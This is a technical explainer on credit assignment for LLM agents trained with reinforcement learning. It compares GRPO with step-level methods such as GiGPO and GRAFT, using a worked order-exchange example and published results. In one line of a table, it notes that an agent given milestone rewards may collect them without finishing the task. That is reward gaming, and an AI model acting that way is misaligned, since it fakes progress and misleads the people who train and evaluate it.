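# Credit assignment across long agent trajectories

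## What credit assignment is and how outcome-only training handles it

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action in a sequence contributed to a later result. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. In 1961, Marvin Minsky asked how a learner should divide the credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) collects half a dozen later definitions and finds that they all come back to his question.

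The problem has returned with language models. Developers first trained models to reason by rewarding correct final answers, then used the same method to train agents, which are models that call tools, browse websites and edit files over many rounds. The usual reward, called an outcome reward, is a single number given at the end of an attempt, 1 for success and 0 for failure. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) counts 56 methods from January 2024 to July 2026 that change how this reward is used to credit individual actions, 31 of them for agents alone or for both agents and reasoning. All of them are alternatives to the simple default of giving every action in an attempt the same credit.

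### Steps, tokens and trajectory length

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. When a model answers a maths question in one go, each token is an action, and the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. Agents add a level above this. A step is one complete agent output, such as some reasoning followed by a tool call, together with the environment's response to it. The full sequence of steps in one attempt at a task is a trajectory, or rollout. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, write it as

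τ = (s₁, a₁, r₁), (s₂, a₂, r₂), …, (s_T, a_T, r_T)

where s is the state, a the text the agent produces, r the reward at that step and T the number of steps. With an outcome reward, every r before the last is zero. Credit assignment then has two layers: which step mattered, and which tokens within that step. Zhang adds that an agent usually sees only part of the environment's state, and that a tool or web page can respond unpredictably.

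Published step counts need care because papers define a step differently. *AgentCompass* (2026), an evaluation toolkit, counts one model output plus the tool's response as a step, and gives averages for seven models. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) counts batches of mouse and keyboard actions on desktop tasks, and one batch can contain several clicks. *TRACER* (2026) counts tool calls in retail and telecom customer service. The figures below for ALFWorld, a household simulation, and WebShop, an online shop simulation, both common in this literature, are for the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B and come from *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026).

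| Task type | Benchmark | Average length per task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping simulation | WebShop | about 5 steps | *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* |
| Household simulation | ALFWorld | about 22 steps | *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* |
| Customer service | τ²-bench, retail and telecom | 5–10 tool calls | *TRACER* |
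| Customer service | τ³-bench | 18–48 steps | *AgentCompass* |
| Web research | DeepSearchQA | 10–27 steps | *AgentCompass* |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Pro | 30–76 steps | *AgentCompass* |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Multilingual | 19–100 steps | *AgentCompass* |
| Desktop use | OSWorld | 6–70 batches | Aggarwal and colleagues |
| Desktop use | OSWorld 2.0 | 43–237 batches | Aggarwal and colleagues |

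The table's ranges cover different models, which vary widely in how many steps they take. On the same SWE-bench Multilingual tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 19 steps and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview almost 100. Some trajectories are much longer than those in the table. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports an average of 318 steps for Claude Opus 4.7, and *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) describes a coding session with 27 user messages in which the agent took over 1,000 steps. Feng and colleagues report that an ALFWorld attempt can reach its 50-step limit and exceed 20,000 tokens, and Zhang cites a software-engineering setup that averaged about 64 steps and 131,000 tokens.

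### An example: exchanging an item in an order

In a small invented example, a customer wants to exchange an item in an order for a different product. The agent looks up the customer and opens the order, and both steps always work. With the order open, it searches for the right product with probability 1/3 and for the wrong one with probability 2/3. After a wrong search, it goes back to the order with probability 0.6; otherwise it submits the wrong exchange and fails. After a right search, it submits the correct exchange request, which succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the request times out and the attempt fails. The final reward is 1 for a correct exchange and 0 otherwise.

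The chance of eventual success from each point follows directly. After the right search it is 0.9. After a wrong search it is 0.6 times the chance with the order open, because going back is the only way to recover. Writing V for the chance with the order open:

V = 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.6 × V = 0.3 + 0.4 × V

so V = 0.5, and the chance after a wrong search is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A wrong search therefore hurts, but it is far from fatal.

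### Return, value and advantage

The return is the reward that follows from a given step onward:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, treat it as a way to reduce noise that also adds some bias, since a discount below 1 in effect ignores consequences much more than 1/(1−γ) steps away. At γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, and many of the desktop trajectories above are longer than that. The order exchange uses no discount (γ = 1), so the return from every step is the final reward.

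Two averages of the return describe how well things stand. In both, E means the average over everything that could happen next if the current agent carries on:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The value V(s) is the expected return from a state. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking a particular action there. Their difference is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

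An action's advantage measures how much better it is than what the agent does on average in that state. With the order open, the right search has an action value of 0.9 and an advantage of 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, while the wrong search has an action value of 0.3 and an advantage of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. After a wrong search, going back to the order has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2, and submitting the wrong exchange has an advantage of 0 − 0.3 = −0.3.

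The temporal-difference (TD) error is what a single step reveals:

δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

In words, the TD error is the reward just received plus the value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. When a correct exchange request goes through, the TD error is 1 − 0.9 = +0.1. When it times out, the TD error is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. These average to zero (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9), which is the advantage of submitting the request, since the agent always does so at that point. Schulman and colleagues show that whenever V is exact, the TD error equals the advantage on average. A single TD error can still reflect luck in the environment's response as well as the quality of the action.

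Training needs a rule that turns these numbers into changes in the model. The standard one is the policy gradient:

g = E[ Σₜ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the agent's probability of choosing the action it took, and ∇ log π is the direction that moves the model's weights to make that action more likely. The rule multiplies this direction by the return minus a baseline b, so an action becomes more likely if the return that follows is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

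The baseline does not change the average gradient, as long as it does not depend on the action. Action probabilities in a given state sum to one, so an equal push on every possible action cancels out. Schulman and colleagues prove this for any baseline that is fixed before the agent acts, and note that multiplying by the advantage gives almost the lowest noise possible. Nobody knows the true advantage in a real task, so it has to be estimated. One option is to train a second model, a critic, to predict V.

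### GRPO and the single number

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to do without a critic. A critic is typically about as large as the model in training, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token carries a reward. GRPO instead samples a group of N outputs for the same question, scores each one, and compares the scores R₁ to R_N:

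Aᵢ,ₜ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_N)) / std(R₁, …, R_N)

The right side doesn't depend on the token index t, so every token of output i gets the same advantage. The full training objective also limits how far a single update can shift a token's probability, penalizes drift from a reference model, and averages over the length of each output. This averaging gives each token of a longer output a smaller share of the update, but all tokens in the same output get an equal share.

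GRPO needs very little change to work for agents. As Feng and colleagues describe it, the agent attempts the same task N times from the same starting state, and the final reward of each trajectory replaces the score of each answer. All the steps in a trajectory, and all the tokens the agent wrote in them, share one number.

Consider a group of four rollouts of the order exchange, each beginning with the customer lookup and the opening of the order. Two succeed and two fail, so the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. (Some software divides by N − 1 when it computes the standard deviation, which would turn the ±1 below into ±0.87.)

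| Rollout | What happens with the order open | Reward | GRPO advantage of every step | TD errors, in order, using the true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right search; request succeeds | 1 | +1 | +0.4, +0.1 |
| B | Wrong search; back to the order; right search; request succeeds | 1 | +1 | −0.2, +0.2, +0.4, +0.1 |
| C | Wrong search; wrong exchange submitted | 0 | −1 | −0.2, −0.3 |
| D | Right search; request times out | 0 | −1 | +0.4, −0.9 |

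Rollout D contains the same correct search as A, but GRPO makes that search less likely because the request later timed out. In B, GRPO makes the wrong search more likely because the agent recovered from it. The last column shows the credit each step would get if the true values were known. The correct search would get +0.4 wherever it occurs, the wrong one would get −0.2, and the timeout in D would affect only the credit for the step where it happened.

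Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the same uniformity from the policy gradient. They point out that each rollout contributes only one direction to the update, weighted by its single advantage. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths problems, the group's gradients lay mostly along about two directions, whether the group had two, four or eight rollouts. The model still learned faster with larger groups, and the experiment did not involve a multi-step agent.

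Dividing by the standard deviation can give very hard and very easy tasks too much weight, which Feng and colleagues call a difficulty bias. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, compared with ±1 in an evenly split group. Feng and colleagues also test a version that divides by a constant instead. If all the attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

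### Why the errors average out, and what that costs

The mistakes in B and D are noise that averages out over enough rollouts. A right search leads to success nine times in ten, so in groups where half the rollouts succeed, it gets +1 nine times and −1 once, an average of +0.8. A wrong search gets +1 three times in ten and −1 otherwise, an average of −0.4. These averages are the true advantages, +0.4 and −0.2, divided by the standard deviation of 0.5. Over many attempts, training therefore pushes the agent toward the right search in proportion to the true advantages.

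GRPO compares later steps with the average for the whole task, not with the value of the state the agent has reached. After a wrong search the true value is 0.3, but the group mean stays around 0.5. Before the division by the standard deviation, going back to the order then averages 0 when its advantage is +0.2, and submitting the wrong exchange averages −0.5 when its advantage is −0.3. Both figures are too low by 0.2. This offset adds noise, but it is the same for both actions, so the gap of 0.5 between them remains. By the baseline result of Schulman and colleagues, an offset fixed before the action does not change the average update. Mishra and colleagues call the offset a bias and conclude that GRPO is inherently a method for single-turn tasks, which seems too strong.

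Schulman and colleagues observe that the variance of the policy gradient grows with the length of the task, because the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of everything before and after it. With more noise, it takes more samples to tell whether an action helped. As a rough estimate, if the success rate is around one half, the final reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, and distinguishing an advantage of size a from zero at two standard errors takes about 1/a² occurrences of the action. That is 25 occurrences for an advantage of 0.2 and 400 for an advantage of 0.05.

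Typical advantages also shrink as tasks get longer. The TD errors along a rollout add up to the final reward minus the starting value, as the table shows (+0.5 for A and B, −0.5 for C and D). With exact values the errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the final reward, which is at most 0.25. In a 4-step task, the typical advantage is therefore at most 0.25, which takes about 16 occurrences to detect. In a 64-step task it is at most about 0.06, which takes about 256. A task 16 times as long therefore needs 16 times as many rollouts, each 16 times as long. This estimate is for a typical step; a single decisive step can be detected much sooner, and a model can also apply what it learns from similar situations.

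Long trajectories also require many more tokens per group of rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question with a maximum of 1,024 tokens each, or at most about 65,000 tokens per group. Sixty-four attempts at the software-engineering task, at 131,000 tokens per trajectory, would take more than 8 million.

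## Measuring what the final reward fails to teach

Step-level credit requires extra rollouts, a second model or hand-written checks, so it makes sense to first find out what the agent fails to learn in an ordinary GRPO run. Four things are worth measuring: how many groups provide no signal, how often the agent repeats itself, how often different rollouts reach the same state, and how much success depends on any one step. The first three can be measured from the training logs, but the fourth requires changing a step and running new rollouts. The results can shift a lot during training, so all four should be measured both early and late.

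### Dead groups

A dead group is one whose rollouts all get the same reward. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability p, a group of N rollouts is dead with probability

pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ

The order exchange succeeds half the time, so one in eight groups of four rollouts is dead. With eight rollouts per group, the share of dead groups is under 1% at a success rate of 50%, 43% at 10% or 90%, and 92% at 1% or 99%. Hard tasks therefore produce dead groups early in training, and mastered tasks produce them late. It helps to log all-failure and all-success groups separately. When every rollout fails, some may still contain partial progress that a step-level signal could reward. When every rollout succeeds, the remedy is a harder task. Dead groups also need to be counted directly because the average success rate can hide them. If half the tasks always succeed and half always fail, the average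 is 50% even though every group is dead.

A large share of rollouts can go to tasks the agent has nearly mastered. *STEP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent on desktop tasks from OSWorld, giving each task the same number of attempts. About 60% of the agent's successful rollouts came from tasks where it already succeeded more than 80% of the time, even early in training, when there were few such tasks.

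Dead groups can also do harm. When the advantages are zero, GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model still changes the model, and so does the entropy bonus that some versions add to encourage varied output. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted training tasks into six buckets by how much the reward varied within each group. The reward's contribution to the update grew with this variation, while that of the penalty and bonus stayed flat, so the penalty and bonus drove most of the update in the lowest buckets. Training only on the tasks whose rewards varied most improved results in planning, maths, web navigation and code execution.

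### Repeated actions and the echo trap

The simplest measure of repetition is the share of steps where the agent takes an action it has already tried in the same state. In the order exchange, about 27% of attempts contain at least two wrong searches. As with rollout B, GRPO rewards every wrong search in the attempts that still succeed.

In *ProAS*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked each action against a graph of known successful paths. In successful rollouts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, about 42% of actions in ALFWorld and 40% in WebShop matched nothing in the graph. These figures may overstate the share of wasted actions, because actions on a valid route missing from the graph also count as mismatches.

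Repetition can also appear in the agent's reasoning. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on WebShop and three simple games: a choice between two gambles, a box-pushing puzzle and a walk across slippery ice. In the gambling game, the model fell into what they call the echo trap: its reasoning was varied at first but later settled into the same few phrases, and performance collapsed.

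Zhang describes the echo trap as agents falling into repetitive, safe behaviour because uniform credit is too noisy. The original evidence is narrower, since the repetition was in the reasoning text and the rollouts had at most five steps. Training with a critic delayed the collapse in the gambling and box-pushing games but did not prevent it, and WebShop training did not collapse. Uniform credit may contribute to the echo trap, but these experiments don't isolate it as the cause.

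The spread of rewards within a group sometimes gave an early warning of collapse. In the ice game, with a critic, the spread dropped sharply at training iteration 40, and the average reward collapsed at iteration 90. In the box-pushing game, both fell at about the same time, so there was no warning. Keeping only the 75% of tasks with the most varied rewards delayed the collapse in the ice game from iteration 100 to 140, and keeping only 50% prevented it. The spread also shrinks when an agent masters its tasks, so it should be read alongside the average reward.

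In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues describe models whose reasoning varies between attempts at one task but looks much the same across different tasks. Entropy, a measure of how varied a model's output is, can miss this problem. To detect it, they compute how likely each piece of reasoning would be under every prompt in the batch, then check whether the likelihood is highest under its own prompt. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignores the task would pass about 1.6% of the time. A continuous version of this measure correlated with final performance at +0.39, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

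### States that recur across rollouts

If two rollouts reach the same state and take different actions there, their results give a direct comparison of the two actions. The four rollouts of the order exchange reach the open order five times, because B returns to it. Three of those visits lead to the right search and two to the wrong one. Methods that compare actions at such anchor states need enough of these overlaps.

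Two useful measures are the share of steps taken from states that another rollout also reached and how often the actions at those states differ. Both depend on what counts as the same state. An exact text match will separate pages that differ only in their timestamps, while a loose match may combine pages with different contents.

Chen and colleagues compared by hand 100 failed OSWorld rollouts with successful ones. They found that 78% of the failures contained a sequence of steps identical to one in a success, and judged about 39% of the steps in the failures valid. They conclude that failures mislead the agent, and train only on successes. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, since the penalties on valid steps can average out over many rollouts. The overlap suggests that desktop tasks offer many chances to compare actions, although identical steps don't guarantee identical states.

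### Changing one step and resampling the rest

The most direct test is to restore a state, have the agent choose again, and see whether the final result changes. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *CARL* at 294 states from 70 question-answering tasks that required web-style searches. They resampled the action at each state, let the model continue with its most likely output, and measured the standard deviation of the final reward. The reward barely changed at more than half the states. At about 10% of states, the standard deviation was above 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a reward between 0 and 1.

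Luck can distort this test. In the order exchange, the agent always submits the request after the right search, but the final reward still has a standard deviation of 0.3 because 10% of requests time out. Running several continuations for each action and comparing their averages helps separate the action's effect from luck. As a rough guide, detecting a difference of size d in success rate at two standard errors takes about 2/d² continuations per action. The right and wrong searches differ by 0.6, so detecting that difference takes about 6 continuations each. A difference of 0.2 takes 50, and a difference of 0.05 takes 800.

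Ding and colleagues ran 50 continuations from one ALFWorld state, then 50 more with four bad actions added to the history the agent could see. Success fell from 82% to 58% with the added actions. The environment never executed them, so the experiment measures only how seeing bad actions in the history affects later decisions. Given sampling error alone, the drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 41 percentage points, and the experiment tested only one state.

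They also took one failed 50-step rollout, blocked the original action at four different steps and ran 50 continuations from each. The success rate was 24% after blocking step 3, 16% after step 28, 10% after step 40 and 0% after step 47. They interpret this as evidence that some actions cause more of the later problems than others, but acknowledge that the later interventions also left less time to recover. Keeping the original action and resampling only what follows would give a fairer baseline at each step.

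Running the environment takes up most of the time in such tests. Chen and colleagues found that collecting full desktop rollouts took about 8.5 times as long as generating the same number of steps in parallel from recorded states. Finding out where alternative actions lead therefore takes longer than asking the model for them.

CARL, the training method that Shen and colleagues built on their findings, uses the model's uncertainty about its next action to decide which states to explore, so it doesn't have to test every one. States where the choice of action mattered a lot tended to have higher uncertainty. CARL starts with some full attempts, then branches new ones from states where uncertainty is high and it has tried few actions. Each action's credit is the change in average final reward from the state before it to the state after it. CARL then updates the model only on actions from states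 where it tried at least two actions.

With a 4-billion-parameter model and up to 32 actions per attempt, CARL updated the model on 72% fewer actions per question than GRPO (32 against 115). It also scored higher, with an average F1 (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 59.2 against 57.4. But it generated more actions during rollouts, 141 per question against GRPO's 115.

A comparison with a limit of 10 actions shows where the improvement came from:

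| Training method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.0 |
| Full CARL | 58.4 |
| CARL, also updating on the less important actions | 57.5 |
| CARL, with the final reward in place of credit per action | 52.9 |

Skipping the less important actions raised performance by about 1 point, while removing per-action credit lowered it by more than 5. Selecting the important actions isn't enough if they still receive the final reward as their credit.

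### When rewards arrive during the trajectory

Adding intermediate rewards can give GRPO a learning signal in groups where every attempt earns the same final reward, but it makes the single advantage GRPO assigns to each attempt a less accurate measure of individual steps. Suppose a developer gives the order-exchange agent an extra 0.5 for finding the right product. The agent finds it in 5/9 of attempts, so the average total reward rises from 0.5 to about 0.78. When the agent submits the exchange, it has already collected the 0.5 and can expect another 0.9. Before dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO gives that submission an average credit of 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.78 = +0.62, compared with 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 when there is only a final reward. The submission's true advantage is zero, because the agent has no other option at that step.

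Mishra and colleagues derive the general form of this error at step h:

offset = (r₁ + … + rₕ₋₁) + V(sₕ) − V(s₁)

With a final reward of 0 or 1, the rewards in brackets are all zero, and the offset is the difference between two success probabilities, so its size is at most 1. Rewards along the way remove that limit, because GRPO credits later actions with rewards the agent collected before them.

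Mishra and colleagues conclude that the bias grows in proportion to the step number. GRPO's estimate of one step's advantage can indeed become increasingly inaccurate at later steps, but the average update is still correct, for the same reason as with a final reward. The offset also averages zero across rollouts, because the rewards collected so far plus the value still to come equal the starting value on average. However, the offset's spread can grow, which makes training noisier.

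The usual remedy is to count only the rewards from the current step onward and subtract an estimate of the current state's value. Subtracting the whole-task average instead works poorly, because late steps have less reward left to collect and so tend to look bad whatever the agent does.

### Six conditions that limit the choice

The environment also affects whether a step-level signal is possible. Zhang lists six conditions that can undermine credit estimates and counts how many of 42 published methods are designed to address each one. The counts describe what researchers have worked on and don't show how common the conditions are.

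Three of the conditions concern what happens when someone reruns a step. Hidden dynamics (24 methods) means the same text can lead to different results because of something the transcript doesn't record, such as the load on a shop's server. Partial observation (10 methods) means the agent sees only part of the situation, so a search that looks foolish afterwards may have been sensible given what the agent knew. Limited replay (19 methods) means nobody can reproduce the situation exactly. For example, feeding the old transcript back to the model doesn't undo a database change or unsend an email. Zhang recommends restoring the environment itself and rerunning identical branches several times to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

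Actions can also differ in type, a problem that 20 methods address. A search, a message to the customer and a note to memory play different roles. Assigning credit by token can give different answers from assigning it by step, so it is worth checking whether the conclusions hold for both units. Thirty-two methods address weak local checks, where nobody can tell whether a step was good until much later. A model that scores such steps needs testing against what happens when the agent continues from them.

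The last condition is coupled agents (7 methods), where one agent's action changes what another does. If a second model plays the customer, rewording a question can change the rest of the conversation. Testing for this means changing a message or a role and rerunning the exchange with both agents responding.

Together with the measurements above, these conditions narrow down the available sources of step-level signal. More than one row of the table may apply.

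| What is available | Feasible source of step signal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| An environment that can be saved and restored, where identical reruns give similar results | Several continuations from the same state for each action | Small differences take hundreds of continuations |
| States that recur across rollouts, with different actions taken there | Comparison of the final rewards that follow each action | States that look alike may differ in hidden ways |
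| A known answer for each training task | A critic or judge that sees the answer while scoring steps | A step can look relevant to the answer without having helped |
| Subgoals that a program can check | Milestone rewards for reaching them | The agent may collect the rewards without finishing the task |
| None of these | A critic trained on final rewards, or the plain outcome reward with more rollouts on tasks with mixed results | If every attempt fails, both need easier tasks first |

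## Comparing actions taken from the same state

The average result of several rollouts from the same state can replace a critic's prediction. A developer can look for states that recur in ordinary rollouts, which adds very little computation. If the environment allows it, the developer can instead restore a saved state and run several continuations from it, but this takes many more environment calls.

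### How GiGPO groups actions by state

Feng and colleagues built Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) on recurring states. As in GRPO, the agent first attempts a task N times from the same start. GiGPO then computes a second advantage for each step:

1. It stores every state in a hash table with the state's text as the key, so identical states land in the same entry. A state that turns up more than once is an anchor state.
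2. For each anchor state, it collects all the actions the agent took there, including repeat visits within one rollout.
3. It computes Rₜ, the discounted return that followed each action.
4. It subtracts the group's mean return and divides by a factor F, which is either the group's standard deviation or simply 1: Aˢ = (Rₜ − mean) / F
5. It adds the result to the trajectory advantage Aᴱ from GRPO: A = Aᴱ + ω Aˢ

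Feng and colleagues set the weight ω to 1 without tuning it, and γ to 0.95. Every token in a step gets the same combined advantage.

The four rollouts of the order exchange contain five searches from the open order. A right search followed by a successful request has a return of 0.95, since the reward comes one step later. B's wrong search comes three steps before the reward, so its return is 0.95³, or 0.857. The mean of the five returns is 0.551. With F = 1, the advantages are:

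| Search from the open order | Return | Step advantage | With the trajectory advantage added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0.95 | +0.40 | +0.90 |
| B, wrong | 0.857 | +0.31 | +0.81 |
| B, right | 0.95 | +0.40 | +0.90 |
| C, wrong | 0 | −0.55 | −1.05 |
| D, right | 0 | −0.55 | −1.05 |

The right searches return 0.633 on average and the wrong ones 0.429, so the comparison favours the right search. But grouping by state doesn't remove the effect of luck after the action. D's right search still receives −0.55 because the request later timed out, and B's wrong search receives +0.31 because the agent recovered. Over many rollouts, the two averages would approach about 0.86 and 0.24, a gap three times as large as the one in this group. B also supplies two of the five returns, and both depend on the same final request, so the group provides less information than five independent returns would.

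GiGPO improves on GRPO by changing the baseline. After a wrong search, B goes back to the order (return 0.90) and C submits the wrong exchange (return 0). GiGPO compares these two actions with each other, giving advantages of +0.45 and −0.45, instead of comparing both with the average for the whole task. The comparison is useful only where the actions differ. All four rollouts begin with the same customer lookup, yet the lookup gets a step advantage of +0.45 in A and −0.41 in D. These advantages come only from later steps, and they cancel out across the group.

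The discount also trains the agent to prefer shorter routes, which GRPO's trajectory reward doesn't. If all the rollouts of a task succeed, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, but GiGPO can still rank the actions by how quickly success followed. Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates these differences, turning two returns of 0.95 and 0.857 into +1 and −1. If all the rollouts fail, every return is zero apart from a small penalty that Feng and colleagues apply to invalid actions, so GiGPO can't otherwise rank the actions either.

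### What GiGPO achieved

Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on ALFWorld and WebShop for 150 iterations, with eight rollouts per task and three random seeds. They compared GiGPO with GRPO, PPO (a standard algorithm that trains a critic) and RLOO (which scores each rollout against the average of the others). The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
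|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| RLOO | 69.7 | 75.5 | 52.1 | 65.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, dividing by standard deviation | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO, F = 1 | 86.1 | 90.2 | 67.4 | 75.2 |

GiGPO's gain over GRPO is about 13 points on ALFWorld and 7 to 11 points on WebShop. The choice of F has a much smaller effect. With a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, GiGPO also raised success on a box-pushing puzzle from 67.1% to 81.0%. It works well with remedies for dead groups. DAPO, a GRPO variant that resamples to avoid such groups, reached 66.1% on WebShop with the smaller model, and adding GiGPO raised this to 75.0%.

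Grouping the states and computing the advantages took 0.54 seconds per iteration, or about 0.15% of the total time, while everything else took about 363 seconds. Feng and colleagues report a figure below 0.002%, but they seem to have mislabelled a fraction as a percentage.

In ablations with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing either the trajectory advantage or the step advantage lowered performance. Removing the step advantage hurt most on the harder household tasks and on WebShop. Because the ablations remove the whole step advantage, they don't show how much of the gain comes from grouping by state and how much from the discount.

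### When states rarely repeat

If no state recurs, every step advantage is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO. This was uncommon in ALFWorld. Feng and colleagues found that, throughout training, fewer than 35% of the groups contained only one step. Early on, more than 20% contained ten or more, partly because an untrained agent keeps returning to the same states. By iteration 140, most groups had six to eight steps, close to the number of rollouts.

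Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent has learned a consistent way to do the task. It also suggests that there are fewer different actions left to compare, since eight rollouts that pass through the same states probably take mostly the same actions.

States in ALFWorld and WebShop have short, standard descriptions, but in web research the state is a large amount of retrieved text, so exact matches are rare. One solution is to convert each state to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and merge states whose embeddings are close enough. Feng and colleagues suggest this method but don't test it. It can merge pages that differ only in a price or an order number.

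### Equal screens with different histories

Even exact matching can group actions taken from different states. ALFWorld, for example, can return "Nothing happens." in many situations, so matching on that text alone would group actions from different rooms.

A subtler problem is that the agent's memory can differ between visits to the same state. The order looks the same on B's first and second visits, and in the example the agent finds the right product a third of the time on either visit, so the comparison is fair. But a real agent that remembers its wrong search would probably do better the second time. Its later searches would raise the group's mean and make the first searches look worse than they were.

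*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) calls this context inconsistency and reports that it can severely bias the step advantages. Its method, HGPO, puts each step in several groups. The broadest group matches only the current state, and narrower ones also require the recent history to match. Narrower groups give less biased comparisons but have fewer members, so their averages are noisier. HGPO combines the groups to balance bias against noise, and it needs no additional rollouts or models.

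### Sharing results between rollouts

Several later methods deal with the penalty on D's right search by pooling what happened after the same action in different rollouts. RTMC (Rollout-Tree Monte Carlo) averages the returns for each action before comparing actions:

A(s, a) = mean return after taking a in s − mean return from s

*OpCredit* (2026) describes RTMC as matching rollouts by compact signatures of their states and actions. With the order open, RTMC gives every right search a credit of 0.633 − 0.551 = +0.08 and every wrong one a credit of 0.429 − 0.551 = −0.12, so the credit for D's search now has the correct sign.

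*Back to the Definition* (Yao, Fu et al., 2026) treats RTMC as essentially equivalent to GiGPO. This is correct for the action as a whole, since the advantages of the three right searches add up to about +0.25 under both methods. But each search has its own reasoning text, and GiGPO makes D's reasoning less likely, while RTMC makes it slightly more likely.

*SALT* (Yao et al., 2025) refines GRPO's trajectory advantages by merging matching steps from different rollouts into a graph. Steps with the same state, action and next state share the average of their trajectory advantages. SALT can't correct an action that appears only once. In the order exchange, going back to the order happens only in B, so it keeps B's full advantage.

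Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the value of each state as the average return of all visits to it. To credit an action, they compare the value of the state it leads to with the values of the other states that rollouts reached from the same point. They also compare the change in value with the changes at every other step in the group, which is meant to stop a slightly better choice in an unimportant state from getting as much credit as a decisive one. They add both comparisons to the trajectory advantage and report gains over GRPO of up to 22.2 points on ALFWorld and 14.4 on WebShop.

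GRAFT, by Yao and colleagues, goes further by merging all the rollouts of a task into one graph, with states as nodes and actions as the links between them. It fixes the value of each final state at its reward. Bellman iteration then repeatedly sets every other state's value to the discounted average of the values of the states that followed it, until the values stop changing. An action's credit is the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current one.

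In the order exchange, three of the five searches are right, and two of the three requests that follow succeed. One of the two wrong searches leads back to the open order. Without a discount, the values satisfy:

V(order open) = 3/5 × 2/3 + 2/5 × V(after wrong search)

V(after wrong search) = 1/2 × V(order open)

The solution gives a value of 0.5 for the open order and 0.25 after a wrong search. A simple average over visits would have given 0.5 after a wrong search, because B recovered and succeeded. The graph-based estimate instead uses the open order's value for B's recovery, which also takes D's timeout into account.

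The table compares the credit for each search before any division by a standard deviation. GiGPO and RTMC use the discount of 0.95, and the other rows use none. The Group-Graph row shows only the change in value.

| Method | Right search (A, B, D) | Wrong search (B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.50, +0.50, −0.50 | +0.50, −0.50 |
| GiGPO, step part | +0.40, +0.40, −0.55 | +0.31, −0.55 |
| RTMC | +0.08 each | −0.12 each |
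| SALT | +0.17 each | 0 each |
| Group-Graph | +0.07 each | −0.10 each |
| GRAFT | +0.17 each | −0.25 each |
| True advantage | +0.40 | −0.20 |

Pooling gives the same action the same credit everywhere, but four rollouts are too few to estimate that credit accurately. The true chance of success after the right search is 0.9, but in this group the search led to success two out of three times.

Yao and colleagues prove that the credit from the graph has no error if the environment is deterministic and the state values are exact. Neither condition holds in the order exchange, where even exact values would leave the bad luck of D's timeout in the credit for the submission. A second proof covers estimated values but assumes their errors are small enough. Wrongly merged states can also do more harm in a graph than in GiGPO, where they distort one group, because Bellman iteration carries the error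 back to every state that leads to the merged one.

GRAFT uses its graph to spread information more widely than GiGPO does. Up to 60% of steps in GiGPO drew on the reward of only one rollout, compared with about 20% in GRAFT. Building the graph and computing the credit took 0.43% of training time.

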